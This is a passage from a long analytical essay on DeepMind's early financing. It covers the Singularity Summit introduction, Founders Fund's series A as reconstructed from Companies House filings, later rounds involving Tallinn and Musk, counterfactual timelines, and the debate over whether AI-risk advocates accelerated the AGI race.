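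Most of the qualities that Mallaby thinks attracted the two investors are ones any venture capitalist might look for. Hassabis was likeable and articulate, had been a chess prodigy, and had won an all-round competition in mind games five times. Thiel told Mallaby that people tend to have one company inside them, and that for Hassabis it was building AGI. Mallaby called this kind of founder a missionary and said investors prize missionaries because they will never quit.

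All this describes how Thiel and Nosek saw Hassabis after he had succeeded, and they would have described him in much the same way whatever they had thought in 2010. It also doesn't explain why they accepted his mission. Hassabis's tirelessness would not have made an impossible goal worth funding, so they must also have believed that AGI was possible, or at least that a small chance of it justified the investment. The Singularity movement is a likely source of Thiel's belief. Mallaby did not say where Nosek got his.

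### Yudkowsky's part and Nosek's compared

The accounts that feature Yudkowsky are compatible with the one that features Nosek, because the Times described how Hassabis got to speak to Thiel, while Mallaby explained to Ferriss how Founders Fund decided to invest. If the Substack *Book review* summarises the biography correctly, Mallaby also accepts that Yudkowsky made the introduction.

Mallaby also had reasons to dwell on Nosek. His previous book was a history of venture capital, so he is interested in how partners persuade each other. In the interview, he was answering a question about Nosek from Ferriss, who had once invested in Founders Fund and thought Nosek deserved much more credit than he got. Someone relying only on that interview could easily overrate Nosek, and someone relying only on the Times could overrate Yudkowsky.

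Mallaby's account is still the better source on the decision to invest. He talked to Thiel as well as Hassabis, and he explains how the firm overcame a specific objection that the Times article does not mention. None of the accounts mentions Yudkowsky after the party, either at the pitch in the kitchen or advising Thiel on whether the founders' plan was any good, though he probably knew more about Legg's views than anyone at Founders Fund did.

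But the introduction came first, and Nosek's advocacy may have depended on it. Mallaby did not tell Ferriss how Nosek met Hassabis. If Thiel brought them together after the pitch, Nosek's involvement also resulted from the Summit. If they met separately while Hassabis was on the West Coast looking for money, DeepMind had a second connection to Founders Fund, and the party mattered less than the Times made it seem.

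The first investment was also small enough to need only two willing partners. Mallaby said the firm was content with a deal of about $2 million, but when DeepMind came back for larger sums, the other partners asked harder questions, including whether there would be a product. Hassabis told Mallaby that this question exasperated him, because AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, and anyone who asked what the "widget" was had not understood the idea. Thiel had been hearing that idea at Singularity Summits since 2006.

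## Financial records of the donors and investors

Thiel's money reached the Singularity Institute about five years before it reached DeepMind. The early gifts to the Institute are on record mainly because it ran public fundraising drives. DeepMind, as a British company, had to report its share issues to a public register, so anyone can work out almost to the pound what its first investors paid. The figures for the Institute's donors are much rougher.

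### Gifts to the Singularity Institute

Thiel began by matching other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* counts the drive as a success, so it raised about $200,000, half of it from Thiel. In May 2007 he put up half of a second matching fund, worth $400,000, according to *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club. If other donors used up the whole fund, that drive raised $800,000, and Thiel's $200,000 was a quarter of it.

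| Date | Donor | Gift to the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel | $100,000 in matching funds |
| May 2007 | Thiel | $200,000, half of a $400,000 matching fund |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Up to $125,000 in matching funds between them |
| No dates given | Thiel Foundation | The rest of a total of more than $1,627,000 |

The total in the last row also comes from Live Forever Club. The two dated gifts account for $300,000, and the remaining $1.3 million or so is undated. The dates matter because money Thiel gave after August 2010 could not have helped Hassabis and Legg meet him. Forbes described his support in 2009 as more than $100,000. It is unlikely to have described a million dollars that way, so most of the undated money probably came later.

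Thiel's share of the Institute's income is uncertain because neither source gives its income year by year. He probably provided between a quarter and a half of the money from the two drives. His influence on the Institute's budget may have been larger, since some people presumably gave because he had promised to match their donations. For scale, the Institute discovered in November 2009 that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's first gift.

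Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, appears later in the record, when he and Evans, another donor, matched gifts from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. The *Timeline* does not list each donor's share of the $125,000.

Thiel also invested $500,000 in MetaMed, a medical advisory company that Michael Vassar co-founded in 2012 after stepping down as the Institute's president. Tallinn was involved in the company too. MetaMed is a useful comparison with DeepMind because Thiel probably knew Vassar through the Institute, but the company had nothing to do with building AGI. So the Institute could lead Thiel to founders he would finance even if their companies weren't working on AGI.

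### Incorporation and the first shares

Companies House, Britain's register of companies, shows that DeepMind was incorporated as Friars 2022 Limited on 23 September 2010, less than six weeks after the Summit. The number in the name, and the professional secretarial firm that first handled the paperwork, suggest that the founders took over a ready-made company. It became DeepMind Technologies Limited on 15 November, the date people often give for its founding. Notices naming Hassabis as a director and Suleyman as company secretary reached the register on 8 December.

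The founders pitched to Thiel before they incorporated DeepMind, but his interest may not have been why they incorporated, since they would have needed a company to take money from any investor.

Companies House lists two early share issues, on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011. The first investment, series A, is much more likely to date from the second. The company filed the notice of the February issue together with new articles of association, which set out the rights attached to each class of share. A notice of Nosek's appointment to the board followed on 11 April. In December the company had split its existing shares into smaller units, which looks like preparation for the investment.

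Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* gives a slightly earlier date, 1 February 2011. Either date is about six months after the pitch in Thiel's kitchen. Hassabis remembered Thiel deciding at the first meeting, but the firm evidently took much longer to complete the deal. The argument about London may explain part of the delay, though the legal work for a first investment in a foreign company can also take months.

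### Three figures for the first investment

Published accounts give three different sums for Founders Fund's first investment in DeepMind. The New York Times reported $2.25 million in 2023, and a summary of Mallaby's biography gives £1.4 million. In 2026 Mallaby told Ferriss that the firm got half the company for $2 million ("two million, at a four million valuation").

The first two figures describe the same payment. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011), a list of shareholders that the company had to file every year, shows 2,996,998 series A shares at £0.5714 each. Founders Fund held 2,471,998 of them, which cost about £1.41 million. A pound was worth about $1.61 in late February 2011, so the fund paid roughly $2.27 million. Other investors paid £300,000 for the remaining 525,000 shares, so the whole round raised about £1.71 million, or $2.8 million.

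Mallaby's version is harder to interpret because "a four million valuation" could be DeepMind's value before or after the investors added their $2 million. If the $4 million included the new money, the investors owned half the company. If it didn't, DeepMind was worth $6 million after the investment and they owned a third.

We can check both readings against the filings. DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) shows 3,386,754 ordinary shares at the end of September 2011, in addition to the series A shares. Companies House lists no further share issue between February and that date, so the company had 6,383,752 shares in total after the round.

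| | New money | Value of everybody else's shares | Value of the company afterwards | Share bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million includes the new money | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | 50% |
| $4 million excludes the new money | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | 33.3% |
| Founders Fund, from the filings | £1.41 million ($2.3 million) | £2.24 million ($3.6 million) | £3.65 million ($5.9 million) | 38.7% |
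| All series A investors, from the filings | £1.71 million ($2.8 million) | £1.94 million ($3.1 million) | £3.65 million ($5.9 million) | 46.9% |

Founders Fund therefore bought somewhat less than two-fifths of DeepMind, not half or a third. Mallaby's numbers fit better if he was remembering the whole round in pounds. £1.71 million rounds to two million, £3.65 million rounds to four million, and 46.9% is nearly half. He was speaking from memory in a long interview, and may have mistaken pounds for dollars and attributed the whole round to a single investor.

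The holders of ordinary shares, including the founders, kept 53% of the company. Founders Fund was by far the largest outside investor, but it did not hold enough shares to outvote them. Investors often negotiate special rights beyond their votes, so the percentages do not fully describe who controlled DeepMind.

### Whose money it was

The 2011 return lists three partnerships belonging to Founders Fund III, one of the firm's investment funds, as DeepMind shareholders. Peter Thiel did not hold the shares himself, although people often say that he funded DeepMind. Such a fund pools money from outside investors, and the partners are supposed to earn them a profit. Ferriss, who had put money into the firm in about 2008, wondered during the interview whether he had unknowingly owned a small piece of DeepMind.

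Thiel could give his own money, or his foundation's, to the Institute simply because he found its ideas interesting. Founders Fund, however, bought its shares in DeepMind with money from people who might not have cared about the Singularity. That makes it harder to see the investment as another donation to the movement, though the movement's ideas could still have persuaded Thiel that the investment might be profitable.

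At least one of the smaller series A shareholders had no obvious tie to the movement. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) lists Tomaso Poggio, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how brains and machines learn. Hassabis had held part of his research fellowship at MIT, so Poggio's investment probably came through neuroscience connections. The return also lists Spring Surprise Limited, whose name doesn't identify its owner.

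Timelines Wiki lists Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, as a partner of Founders Fund in the February 2011 round. If Horizons took part, it invested at most £300,000, the total from all investors other than Founders Fund. It may have invested through another company. The timeline may also have combined investors from different rounds, an easy mistake when a start-up does not announce its investors as they join.

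David Gammon, the financier Hassabis had found outside Thiel's circle, joined the board before Nosek. Companies House received notice of Gammon's appointment on 8 March 2011, and he stayed on the board until December, well after Founders Fund invested.

### Series B and Jaan Tallinn

DeepMind raised money again less than a year after its series A. It issued shares on 28 December 2011, 31 January 2012 and 24 February 2012, probably as three instalments of one round. By September 2012, it had issued 4,198,594 series B shares at £3.5237 each, raising about £14.8 million, or $23 million at the exchange rate of the time.

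The price per share had risen about sixfold in ten months, although DeepMind still had nothing to sell. At the new price, the company was worth about £37 million. The series B shares made up 40% of the company, and the ordinary shares fell from 53% to 32%. For the first time, people who had bought shares in the investment rounds held most of the company.

Tallinn joined at this stage. He has written that he took no part in series A, and that his investment fund bought shares in series B and C, ending up with about 1% of the company. The register is consistent with this. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* date his appointment as a director to 23 December 2011, five days before the company issued its first series B shares. Gammon resigned on the same day, and Legg and Suleyman became directors.

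Tallinn therefore did not help bring about DeepMind's founding or its first investment, though people sometimes name him alongside Thiel as one of its original backers. When he joined the board, the company was more than a year old and had been using Founders Fund's money for most of a year.

The filings show when Tallinn became involved with DeepMind, but not why. Concern about safety is a likely motive, since he had been giving to the Institute for a year, and in May and June 2011 he exchanged messages about its work with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Dario Amodei, an acquaintance of Legg's who now heads Anthropic, joined their first telephone call. But Tallinn had made his money in a European technology company, and he might have wanted shares in another promising one regardless of his views on AI risk.

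A shareholder with about 1% would not usually get a board seat, so the founders or the other investors probably wanted Tallinn for more than his money. If they wanted his views on safety, AI safety advocacy had some influence inside DeepMind from the end of 2011. Legg recalled making the company's first safety hire in about 2013, while Tallinn was a director. The timing is consistent with Tallinn having influenced the hire, but Legg had his own long-standing reasons to make it and did not credit Tallinn.

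### Series C and the missing lead investor

DeepMind probably raised about £24.7 million, or about $40 million, in series C, judging by the increase in its share premium during 2013. Share premium is the money that investors have paid a British company above the face value of its shares. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) lists a share premium of £16.7 million at the end of 2012 and £41.4 million at the end of 2013. The first figure is within about £200,000 of what series A and B should have produced together, so the method seems sound.

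Companies House lists a share issue on 2 December 2013, probably the series C round or the last part of it. Less than eight weeks later, on 24 January 2014, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn resigned as directors and three new directors took over on Google's behalf.

| Round | Date of issue | Price per share | Money raised | Investors known to have taken part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 25 February 2011 | £0.5714 | £1.71 million ($2.8 million) | Founders Fund; probably Poggio and Spring Surprise Limited |
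| Series B | 28 December 2011 to 24 February 2012 | £3.5237 | £14.8 million ($23 million) | Tallinn's fund |
| Series C | Probably 2 December 2013 | Not known | About £24.7 million ($40 million) | Founders Fund; Tallinn's fund |

Two accounts disagree about what Founders Fund did in series C. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek kept promising Hassabis that the firm would lead the next round. The lead investor negotiates the price and usually puts in the most money, and its commitment reassures other investors. Mallaby said Founders Fund pulled out as leader of series C at the last minute but still invested. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest any more.

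The review summarizes Mallaby's book, so his more specific statement deserves more weight. The two versions may also describe different people. Thiel could have lost interest in 2012, while Nosek, who was allowed under the firm's rules to back companies he believed in, could have secured a smaller investment the following year.

Founders Fund's shareholding shows that it invested much more money after series A. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that the fund owned 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or 27.4%, when Google bought the company. The fund had therefore added about 2 million shares to its original 2.5 million. At the series B price, the added shares would have cost £7.1 million, five times the first investment. If the fund had bought nothing after series A, it would have finished with 15%.

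This count cannot settle the dispute, because the fund could have bought all the extra shares in series B, before Thiel's reported change of mind. But it does show that the firm was still enthusiastic after the first small deal. Somebody persuaded the partners, despite their doubts, to commit several million pounds more.

Series C investors cannot have received all the shares that DeepMind issued after September 2012. Hassabis held 3,435,605 shares at the sale, more than all the ordinary shares that existed in 2012, so the company must have issued new shares to him or he must have bought some from other people. He finished with about 21% of DeepMind, and Founders Fund was still the larger shareholder.

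Founders Fund played its largest part in DeepMind's financing at the beginning, when it supplied more than four-fifths of series A. That round produced only about 4% of the roughly £41 million that DeepMind raised before its sale. If the Singularity movement affected DeepMind's finances through Thiel, it did so mainly when a small sum was enough to start the company, while later investors could judge an existing team.

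### Elon Musk and the sale to Google

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, owned 505,051 DeepMind shares through a trust by the time of the sale, according to Pulse. That was 3.1% of the company, about three times Tallinn's stake. Musk may have come to DeepMind through his ties to Founders Fund, since Nosek had invested heavily in SpaceX. He is unlikely to have invested much, if anything, in series A, because the 2011 return shows that investors other than Founders Fund paid only £300,000 in total.

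The LessWrong *Book review* says that Musk boasted about his small stake in DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page, which possibly prompted Google to buy the company. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, allegedly to protect it for humanity. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The reviewer adds that it was doubtful Musk could raise the money DeepMind needed without Thiel's support.

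Mallaby put DeepMind's sale price at $650 million, while Pulse reported about $600 million. If every share sold for the same amount, Founders Fund received between $164 million and $178 million, and its first shares were worth about forty times what it had paid for them. By the same calculation, Musk received about $20 million and Tallinn's fund about $6 million. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2014) dates the transfer of the old shareholders' shares to 17 March, some weeks after the directors changed.

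Nobody could have counted on this profit in 2011, so we can't infer from it why Founders Fund invested. But it does show how Thiel's donations to the Institute differed from his firm's investment in DeepMind. He could expect nothing back from the Institute except its work, while his firm had bought the right to a large share of any financial gains if DeepMind succeeded.

### Donors to the Institute who also invested in DeepMind

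Thiel and Tallinn are the only people known to have put money into both the Institute and DeepMind. Evans appears only as a donor to the Institute, and Musk only as an investor in DeepMind.

| Person | Singularity Institute | DeepMind | Gap between first payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | $100,000 in 2005–06 and $200,000 in 2007; more than $1,627,000 in all | £1.41 million in February 2011 through Founders Fund, and more later | About five years |
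| Tallinn | Part of a $125,000 match in December 2010 and January 2011 | Series B and C through his investment fund, for about 1% | About one year |

Both men gave to the Institute before investing in DeepMind. That order would fit either explanation: the Institute led them to DeepMind, or each man already believed that AGI was coming and looked for ways to act on that belief. The Institute was ten years old when DeepMind was founded, so anyone with an early interest in AGI could have funded it long before DeepMind existed.

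Some overlap was also likely because so few rich people took AGI seriously. If there were only ten in 2010, for example, organisations that wanted to build AGI and those that wanted to warn people about it would have had to ask the same ten for money. It would then be unsurprising for two organisations to share two funders, even if neither had influenced the other.

Tallinn's first matching drive for the Institute opened on 21 December 2010, and DeepMind issued shares the next day. He did not invest in DeepMind until a year later. The close dates and his later seat on DeepMind's board could give the false impression that he financed both at once.

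Thiel's gifts could have led to the investment more directly, because they helped support the organisation that ran the Summit, where Hassabis got his chance to approach Thiel. Thiel may therefore have helped pay for the event that brought DeepMind to him. How much this matters depends on whether the 2010 Summit needed his money. His two dated gifts were at least three years old by then, and the Summit had other sponsors and sold tickets.

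## Would DeepMind have been founded and funded anyway?

Around 2010, several founders besides Hassabis and Legg were trying to build a general intelligence. They paid for the work from private fortunes, contracts, grants and venture capital. There are too few of these companies for statistics, but they give some idea of what a founder could raise with or without help from Founders Fund or the Singularity movement.

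### Other companies with the same aim

| Company | Started | Main early money | Ties to the movement | Founders Fund | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive AI (Peter Voss) | 2001 | Voss and private backers | Transhumanist mailing lists | No | Turned to software that answers business telephone calls |
| Novamente and OpenCog (Ben Goertzel) | 2001 and 2008 | Contract work, the Singularity Institute, later Hong Kong government grants | Very close | No | OpenCog continued as a small open-source project |
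| Numenta (Jeff Hawkins) | 2005 | Its founders | None of importance | No | Stayed small and independent |
| Vicarious (Scott Phoenix and Dileep George) | 2010 | Founders Fund, Dustin Moskovitz and others | Mainly through its investors | Yes | Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022 |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Founders Fund | Legg, and the 2010 Summit | Yes | Google bought it in 2014 |

Numenta is the clearest case of a company that owed the movement nothing. Hawkins had made his money from the PalmPilot, a pocket computer, and he started Numenta in California with his long-standing business partner, Donna Dubinsky, and a young engineer, Dileep George. He believed that the brain's cortex uses one general method of learning and that programmers could copy it, which is close to what Hassabis proposed at the 2010 Summit. But Hawkins did not share the movement's central expectation,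 because he thought a sudden explosion of machine intelligence would never happen. He could start his company because he and Dubinsky were rich, whereas Hassabis, whose games studio had closed in 2005, needed outside funding.

Vicarious is the best comparison with DeepMind. George left Numenta and founded it with Scott Phoenix in 2010, and they too wanted to build a general intelligence from ideas about the brain. Founders Fund was one of its first investors, and Vicarious announced the investment in February 2011, the month of DeepMind's series A. So the firm backed two AGI companies at almost the same time, and its interest in Vicarious did not depend on Hassabis's conversation with Thiel about chess.

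This makes Yudkowsky's introduction look less important and the partners' beliefs more important. A firm that was ready to fund AGI might well have listened to Hassabis however he had reached it. But both companies got their money through a personal connection. Phoenix already knew the partners from his time as an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, which means the firm gave him a desk while he looked for a company to start. Hassabis, who was in London, didn't know them and had to make a connection.

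Vicarious also had backers from outside Thiel's firm, including Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Adam D'Angelo, formerly Facebook's chief technology officer. Moskovitz's investment company led a $15 million round in August 2012. Some rich people in California were therefore willing to fund AGI research at the time. However, Moskovitz later became one of the largest donors to work on AI risk, so he may not have been independent of the movement's ideas either.

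Goertzel, the Institute's director of research, had much closer ties to the movement than Hassabis or Phoenix. Thiel, as a donor, could easily have heard about Goertzel's work. Founders Fund is not known to have invested in it, and Goertzel continued it with money from contracts, small donations and grants. Voss, who also knew the movement's writers, put his own money into his company and then earned an income from automated telephone calls, which left less time to work on general intelligence.

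Knowing the right people was therefore not enough. Thiel and Nosek chose two teams that were new to the AGI business and passed over Goertzel, whom the Institute had appointed. They may have preferred Hassabis's prizes and publications in neuroscience, or disliked Goertzel's designs, which combined many separate methods in one large system. The failure of Goertzel's first company is a less likely reason, since Hassabis's first company had also failed.

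Money from Founders Fund was not enough for success either, and it does not explain why DeepMind did better than Vicarious, since the fund was the first investor in both. Vicarious raised a further $40 million in 2014 from investors including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and its researchers published a well-known program for reading the distorted letters that websites use to block bots. It then moved into industrial robotics. Intrinsic reportedly bought it for about $100 million, roughly a sixth of DeepMind's price eight years earlier, and some of Vicarious's researchers joined DeepMind.

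### Who else might have paid

No investor is publicly known to have turned DeepMind down in 2010, but some may have, since investors rarely advertise the successful companies they refused and founders seldom name the investors who refused them. Mallaby's account implies that Hassabis had looked for money before he went to San Francisco and had found only David Gammon, who joined the board but is not among the known series A investors.

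The shareholders other than Founders Fund paid £300,000 between them in the first round. If a researcher cost £75,000 a year, including a desk and computers, that sum would have paid for four people for a year, and the whole round of £1.71 million for about 23. Four people could have been enough to keep the company going, and perhaps to produce a result that would attract another investor, but they could not have formed the mix of specialists that Hassabis wanted.

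Even the £300,000 might not have arrived without Founders Fund. Small investors often join a round because a well-known firm has already agreed to lead it, and Tomaso Poggio or the others might not have invested otherwise. The £14.8 million that DeepMind raised less than a year later is ambiguous evidence for the same reason. It shows that other people were willing to fund AGI research by the winter of 2011–12, at six times the price, but they were investing in a company that already had a staff and a famous backer. Hassabis could not have offered them either without the first round.

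Facebook reportedly tried to buy DeepMind in 2013, and Musk tried early in 2014, before the founders accepted Google's bid. By then the founders had a team and results to show, so these offers are weak evidence of what would have happened in 2010. They do suggest that if DeepMind had survived on very little money until 2013, it could easily have raised more then.

Hassabis and Legg could also have kept their research posts and applied for more grants. They would have had to describe their work as neuroscience or machine learning and work with a few students instead of dozens of colleagues. The research would have begun at the same time but gone more slowly, and they would not have founded DeepMind.

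### A delay to DeepMind and a delay to AI

If the first investment had fallen through, DeepMind would have opened later or not at all. But AI as a whole might not have been delayed, because two of the most important events of those years happened elsewhere.

The first was Google Brain, which was started in 2011 by Andrew Ng, a professor at Stanford, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, and Greg Corrado, a neuroscientist at the company. They wanted to see what neural networks could do with far more computing power than university researchers could afford. In 2012 they reported that a network running on 16,000 processor cores, trained on ten million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos, had learned to respond to cats. Mallaby told Ferriss that when DeepMind was looking for money, AI could not recognise a cat. Within about two years AI could do so, without any involvement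 from DeepMind.

The second event was the ImageNet result of autumn 2012. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs had to name the object in each picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a deep neural network that they had trained in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The network was allowed five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the next best team.

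Companies changed their plans within weeks. Metz describes in *Genius Makers* how the three researchers put themselves up for auction in December 2012. Google won with a bid of $44 million, beating Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was by far the smallest of the four bidders and soon dropped out. So by the end of that year, three of the world's largest technology companies were competing for people who could build deep networks, and DeepMind had not created that demand.

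Google Brain also contributed to much of what came next. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls it the training ground for the people who built the later AI companies. Sutskever worked there before he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei joined in October 2015 and left for OpenAI the following July. Chris Olah worked there from 2015 to 2018, then went to OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others. Google Brain was also the main source of the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's large language models.

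*Pathways to AGI* goes too far when it traces every important commercial AI company to Google Brain, since DeepMind had its own staff and methods until Google merged the two in 2023. But its main point is right that the work that led to systems such as ChatGPT ran from Toronto through Google Brain to OpenAI, and most of that work would have existed without DeepMind.

DeepMind could still have affected the pace of that work by frightening its rivals. Musk and Altman started OpenAI in December 2015 partly because they did not want Google, DeepMind's owner by then, to control AGI. Without DeepMind, Google would have seemed less close to building AGI, and the two men might have felt less need to start a competitor. This is the most likely way that a small investment in London could have changed the timing of AI worldwide, and it depends on a few people's fears rather than any technical discovery.

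### An illustration: the first money comes a year late

Suppose the partners at Founders Fund had refused to invest in a London company, and Hassabis had found another backer on the same terms in February 2012. The table illustrates how that delay might have pushed back later events. The dates in the third column are guesses.

| Event | What happened | With a year's delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
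| Series A | February 2011 | February 2012 | The assumption |
| Google Brain starts | 2011 | 2011 | Google used its own staff and money |
| ImageNet result | Autumn 2012 | Autumn 2012 | The work was done in Toronto |
| Series B | Winter 2011–12 | Winter 2012–13 | Investors would have wanted to see some progress first |
| First paper on Atari games | December 2013 | Between mid-2014 and the end of 2014 | DeepMind would have had to hire in a hotter market, but with better tools |
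| Sale to Google | January 2014 | Later, to another buyer, or never | Google might have hired the researchers it wanted one by one |
| OpenAI starts | December 2015 | The same time or somewhat later | Its founders were partly reacting to Google's purchase |

A later start would probably have delayed the Atari program by less than a year. The program combined reinforcement learning with the kind of neural network that had won the ImageNet contest. Two of the researchers who built it, Volodymyr Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu, had trained in the groups of Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. The real DeepMind spent part of its first two years waiting for these ideas to mature, but a company that opened in 2012 could have used them almost at once.

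A later start would have made hiring harder. In 2011 DeepMind could recruit people who had few other places to do such work. By 2013 those people had offers from Google, and at the end of that year Facebook opened a laboratory under LeCun. But David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, joined full-time only in 2013, so a year's delay would not necessarily have kept him away. He had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and Go in 2009, before DeepMind existed. Facebook also had a team working on Go when AlphaGo won, and even without DeepMind somebody would probably have built a program that beat the best human players within a few years.

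A later start would have threatened DeepMind's independence most. When the founders sold the company, it had three years of work behind it and several potential buyers, so they could bargain over safety as well as price. With only two years of work and a cheaper team, they might have accepted a worse offer or lost their best people before getting one. A year's delay might therefore have greatly changed who controlled the science, even if it had little effect on the science itself.

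Without DeepMind, AlphaFold might have come years later. Hassabis wanted AI to be a tool for scientists, and few other companies with his resources would have assigned a large team to predict the shapes of proteins. However, AlphaFold mattered much more to biology than to the race for AGI.

### Estimates of how much sooner AGI might arrive

In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, participants gave very different estimates of how much the people around the forum had sped up the arrival of AGI. Their estimates covered the whole movement, including its part in OpenAI and Anthropic, and no one gave a separate figure for DeepMind's first investment.

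| Position taken in the discussion | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Sceptic about a large effect | Less than 48 months, even if the movement gave AGI research a ten-year head start |
| Participant who was "very angry" about it | About five years on average |
| Participant who doubted an extreme effect | About a 3% chance that it was more than ten years |
| Participant surprised that others said five | Had thought people meant 10 to 40 years |

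The sceptic gave the fullest reasons. He accepted that companies such as DeepMind had brought serious research forward by making it respectable to spend millions on training a general system. But he thought they had changed when the work started much more than when it would finish. Sales of video games would still have funded better graphics chips, and other industries would have funded better chip factories. As chips grew cheaper, more people could have tried large networks, until one of them persuaded an investor. These later researchers would then have advanced very quickly, because so much computing power would already have been available.

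Starting research much earlier can bring AGI only slightly sooner. Suppose, using made-up dates, that serious research starts in 2010 in our world and reaches AGI in 2035. Without the movement, research starts in 2020, but with far better chips, so it takes 18 years instead of 25 and reaches AGI in 2038. In this example, the movement made research start ten years earlier but AGI arrive only three years earlier.

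This reasoning depends on what limits progress. If researchers are mainly short of computing power, latecomers can catch up, because chips improve whether or not anyone is working on AGI. If they need a long series of ideas, each building on the last, latecomers have to work through the same series and will lose most of the ten years. The sceptic recognised this and thought that recent progress had come mostly from trying things on better hardware. The ImageNet result supports him, since the Toronto network relied largely on methods from the 1980s and 1990s. Legg, however, had written in 2009 that the algorithms would be the bottleneck.

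Another participant suggested a similar limit in less detail. He saw no argument for a speed-up of more than about ten years unless hardware had stopped improving, because somebody would have tried the same things once they were cheap enough. Someone else listed researchers who would have been working on AI even if LessWrong had never existed, including Sutskever, Hinton, LeCun, the DeepMind researcher Alex Graves and Hassabis.

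All of these figures are personal judgements, not derived from data. The people who gave them had devoted years of their lives to the movement and might want to believe that it had mattered or that it had done no harm. The sceptic's estimate deserves the most weight because he explained how he reached it and named what would change his mind. DeepMind's first investment was only one part of what these people were estimating, and delaying it by a year would probably have shifted the arrival of AGI by some months at most, if at all.

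### The argument that the movement sped up the race it feared

Altman made the best-known version of the argument in a February 2023 Twitter post. According to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), which lightly edited his words, he credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window (the range of ideas that people can discuss and still be taken seriously), and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

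Altman's post is weak evidence that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded, and much better evidence that leading people in the industry had come to believe he did. Altman co-founded OpenAI and is a good witness on its history, but he was repeating what others had told him about DeepMind, since he was running a location-sharing start-up in 2010. He was also teasing Yudkowsky, who regarded OpenAI as a danger to humanity.

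Two critics have turned the claim into an accusation. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who wrote the article in Salon, thinks there might be no race to build AGI if the people now warning against it had kept quiet. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that they brought about the very thing they wanted to prevent. The argument has five premises:

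1. The movement spread the belief that people could build AGI and that it would be immensely powerful.
2. This belief, and the movement's contacts, helped DeepMind to start sooner than it otherwise would have.
3. DeepMind drew in rivals, and their competition made AI advance faster.
4. Faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.
5. The movement's leaders could have foreseen all this, so they bear part of the responsibility.

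#### Spreading the belief in AGI

Few people dispute that the movement talked about AGI when hardly anyone else would, but it is less clear how many people it persuaded. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) dates AGI's entry into the mainstream to 2018, when OpenAI announced that its mission was to make AGI benefit everybody. If that is right, eighteen years of advocacy by the Institute and eight years of DeepMind had not made AGI an ordinary subject for investors and journalists.

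This supports Altman's remark about the Overton window, since a founder who spoke of AGI in 2010 needed to find an unusual investor. It also means that the movement influenced at most a few rich people, rather than investors in general, though a few were enough for a company that needed about two million dollars.

#### Helping DeepMind to start

Torres claims that without the Summit, DeepMind might not have got going, "or at least not when it did". The claim about timing is easier to defend than the claim that DeepMind might never have started, because Vicarious found several backers in the same months and money for neural networks became plentiful from the end of 2012.

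Torres also notes that Legg wrote to SL4, Yudkowsky's early mailing list, and infers that the two men had been in contact for more than twenty years. If so, they knew each other before their 2008 quarrel. But Legg's ambition to build AGI did not necessarily come from the list, because people who wanted to build it had few other places to discuss it.

Landau-Taylor goes further, and is partly wrong, when he writes that DeepMind relied for its early money on the Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, and names Tallinn as a critical early investor. Tallinn joined only in the second round. Thiel had given to the Institute, but he was never much of a Rationalist, and the money he invested belonged to his firm's clients. The remaining connection is that the founders met their first investor through the Institute's conference.

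#### Drawing in rivals

OpenAI is the main evidence for this premise. Landau-Taylor says Yudkowsky's arguments inspired its founders, and that the immediate trigger was a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tallinn had helped start. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, and within months they helped found OpenAI. In 2021 Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, again because of their views on safety, and Tallinn led its first investment round of $124 million.

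So the movement's ideas had a part in OpenAI and Anthropic that did not depend on DeepMind. This strengthens the accusation that the movement caused the race, but it also makes the movement's part in DeepMind less important to that accusation, which would lose only its earliest example without it.

One reply is that profit would have produced a race anyway. Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against each other for Hinton's group in 2012 because they wanted better products, and they did not need to believe that superintelligence was coming to do so. Landau-Taylor unintentionally gives this argument some support. He recalls that in 2013 he and others worried about a contest between countries, like the Space Race, but that American companies ended up competing for profit instead. Companies that compete for profit need less encouragement from philosophers. Without it, however, they might have put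 their money into products such as translation and image search for several more years before anyone funded general systems.

#### Whether faster is worse

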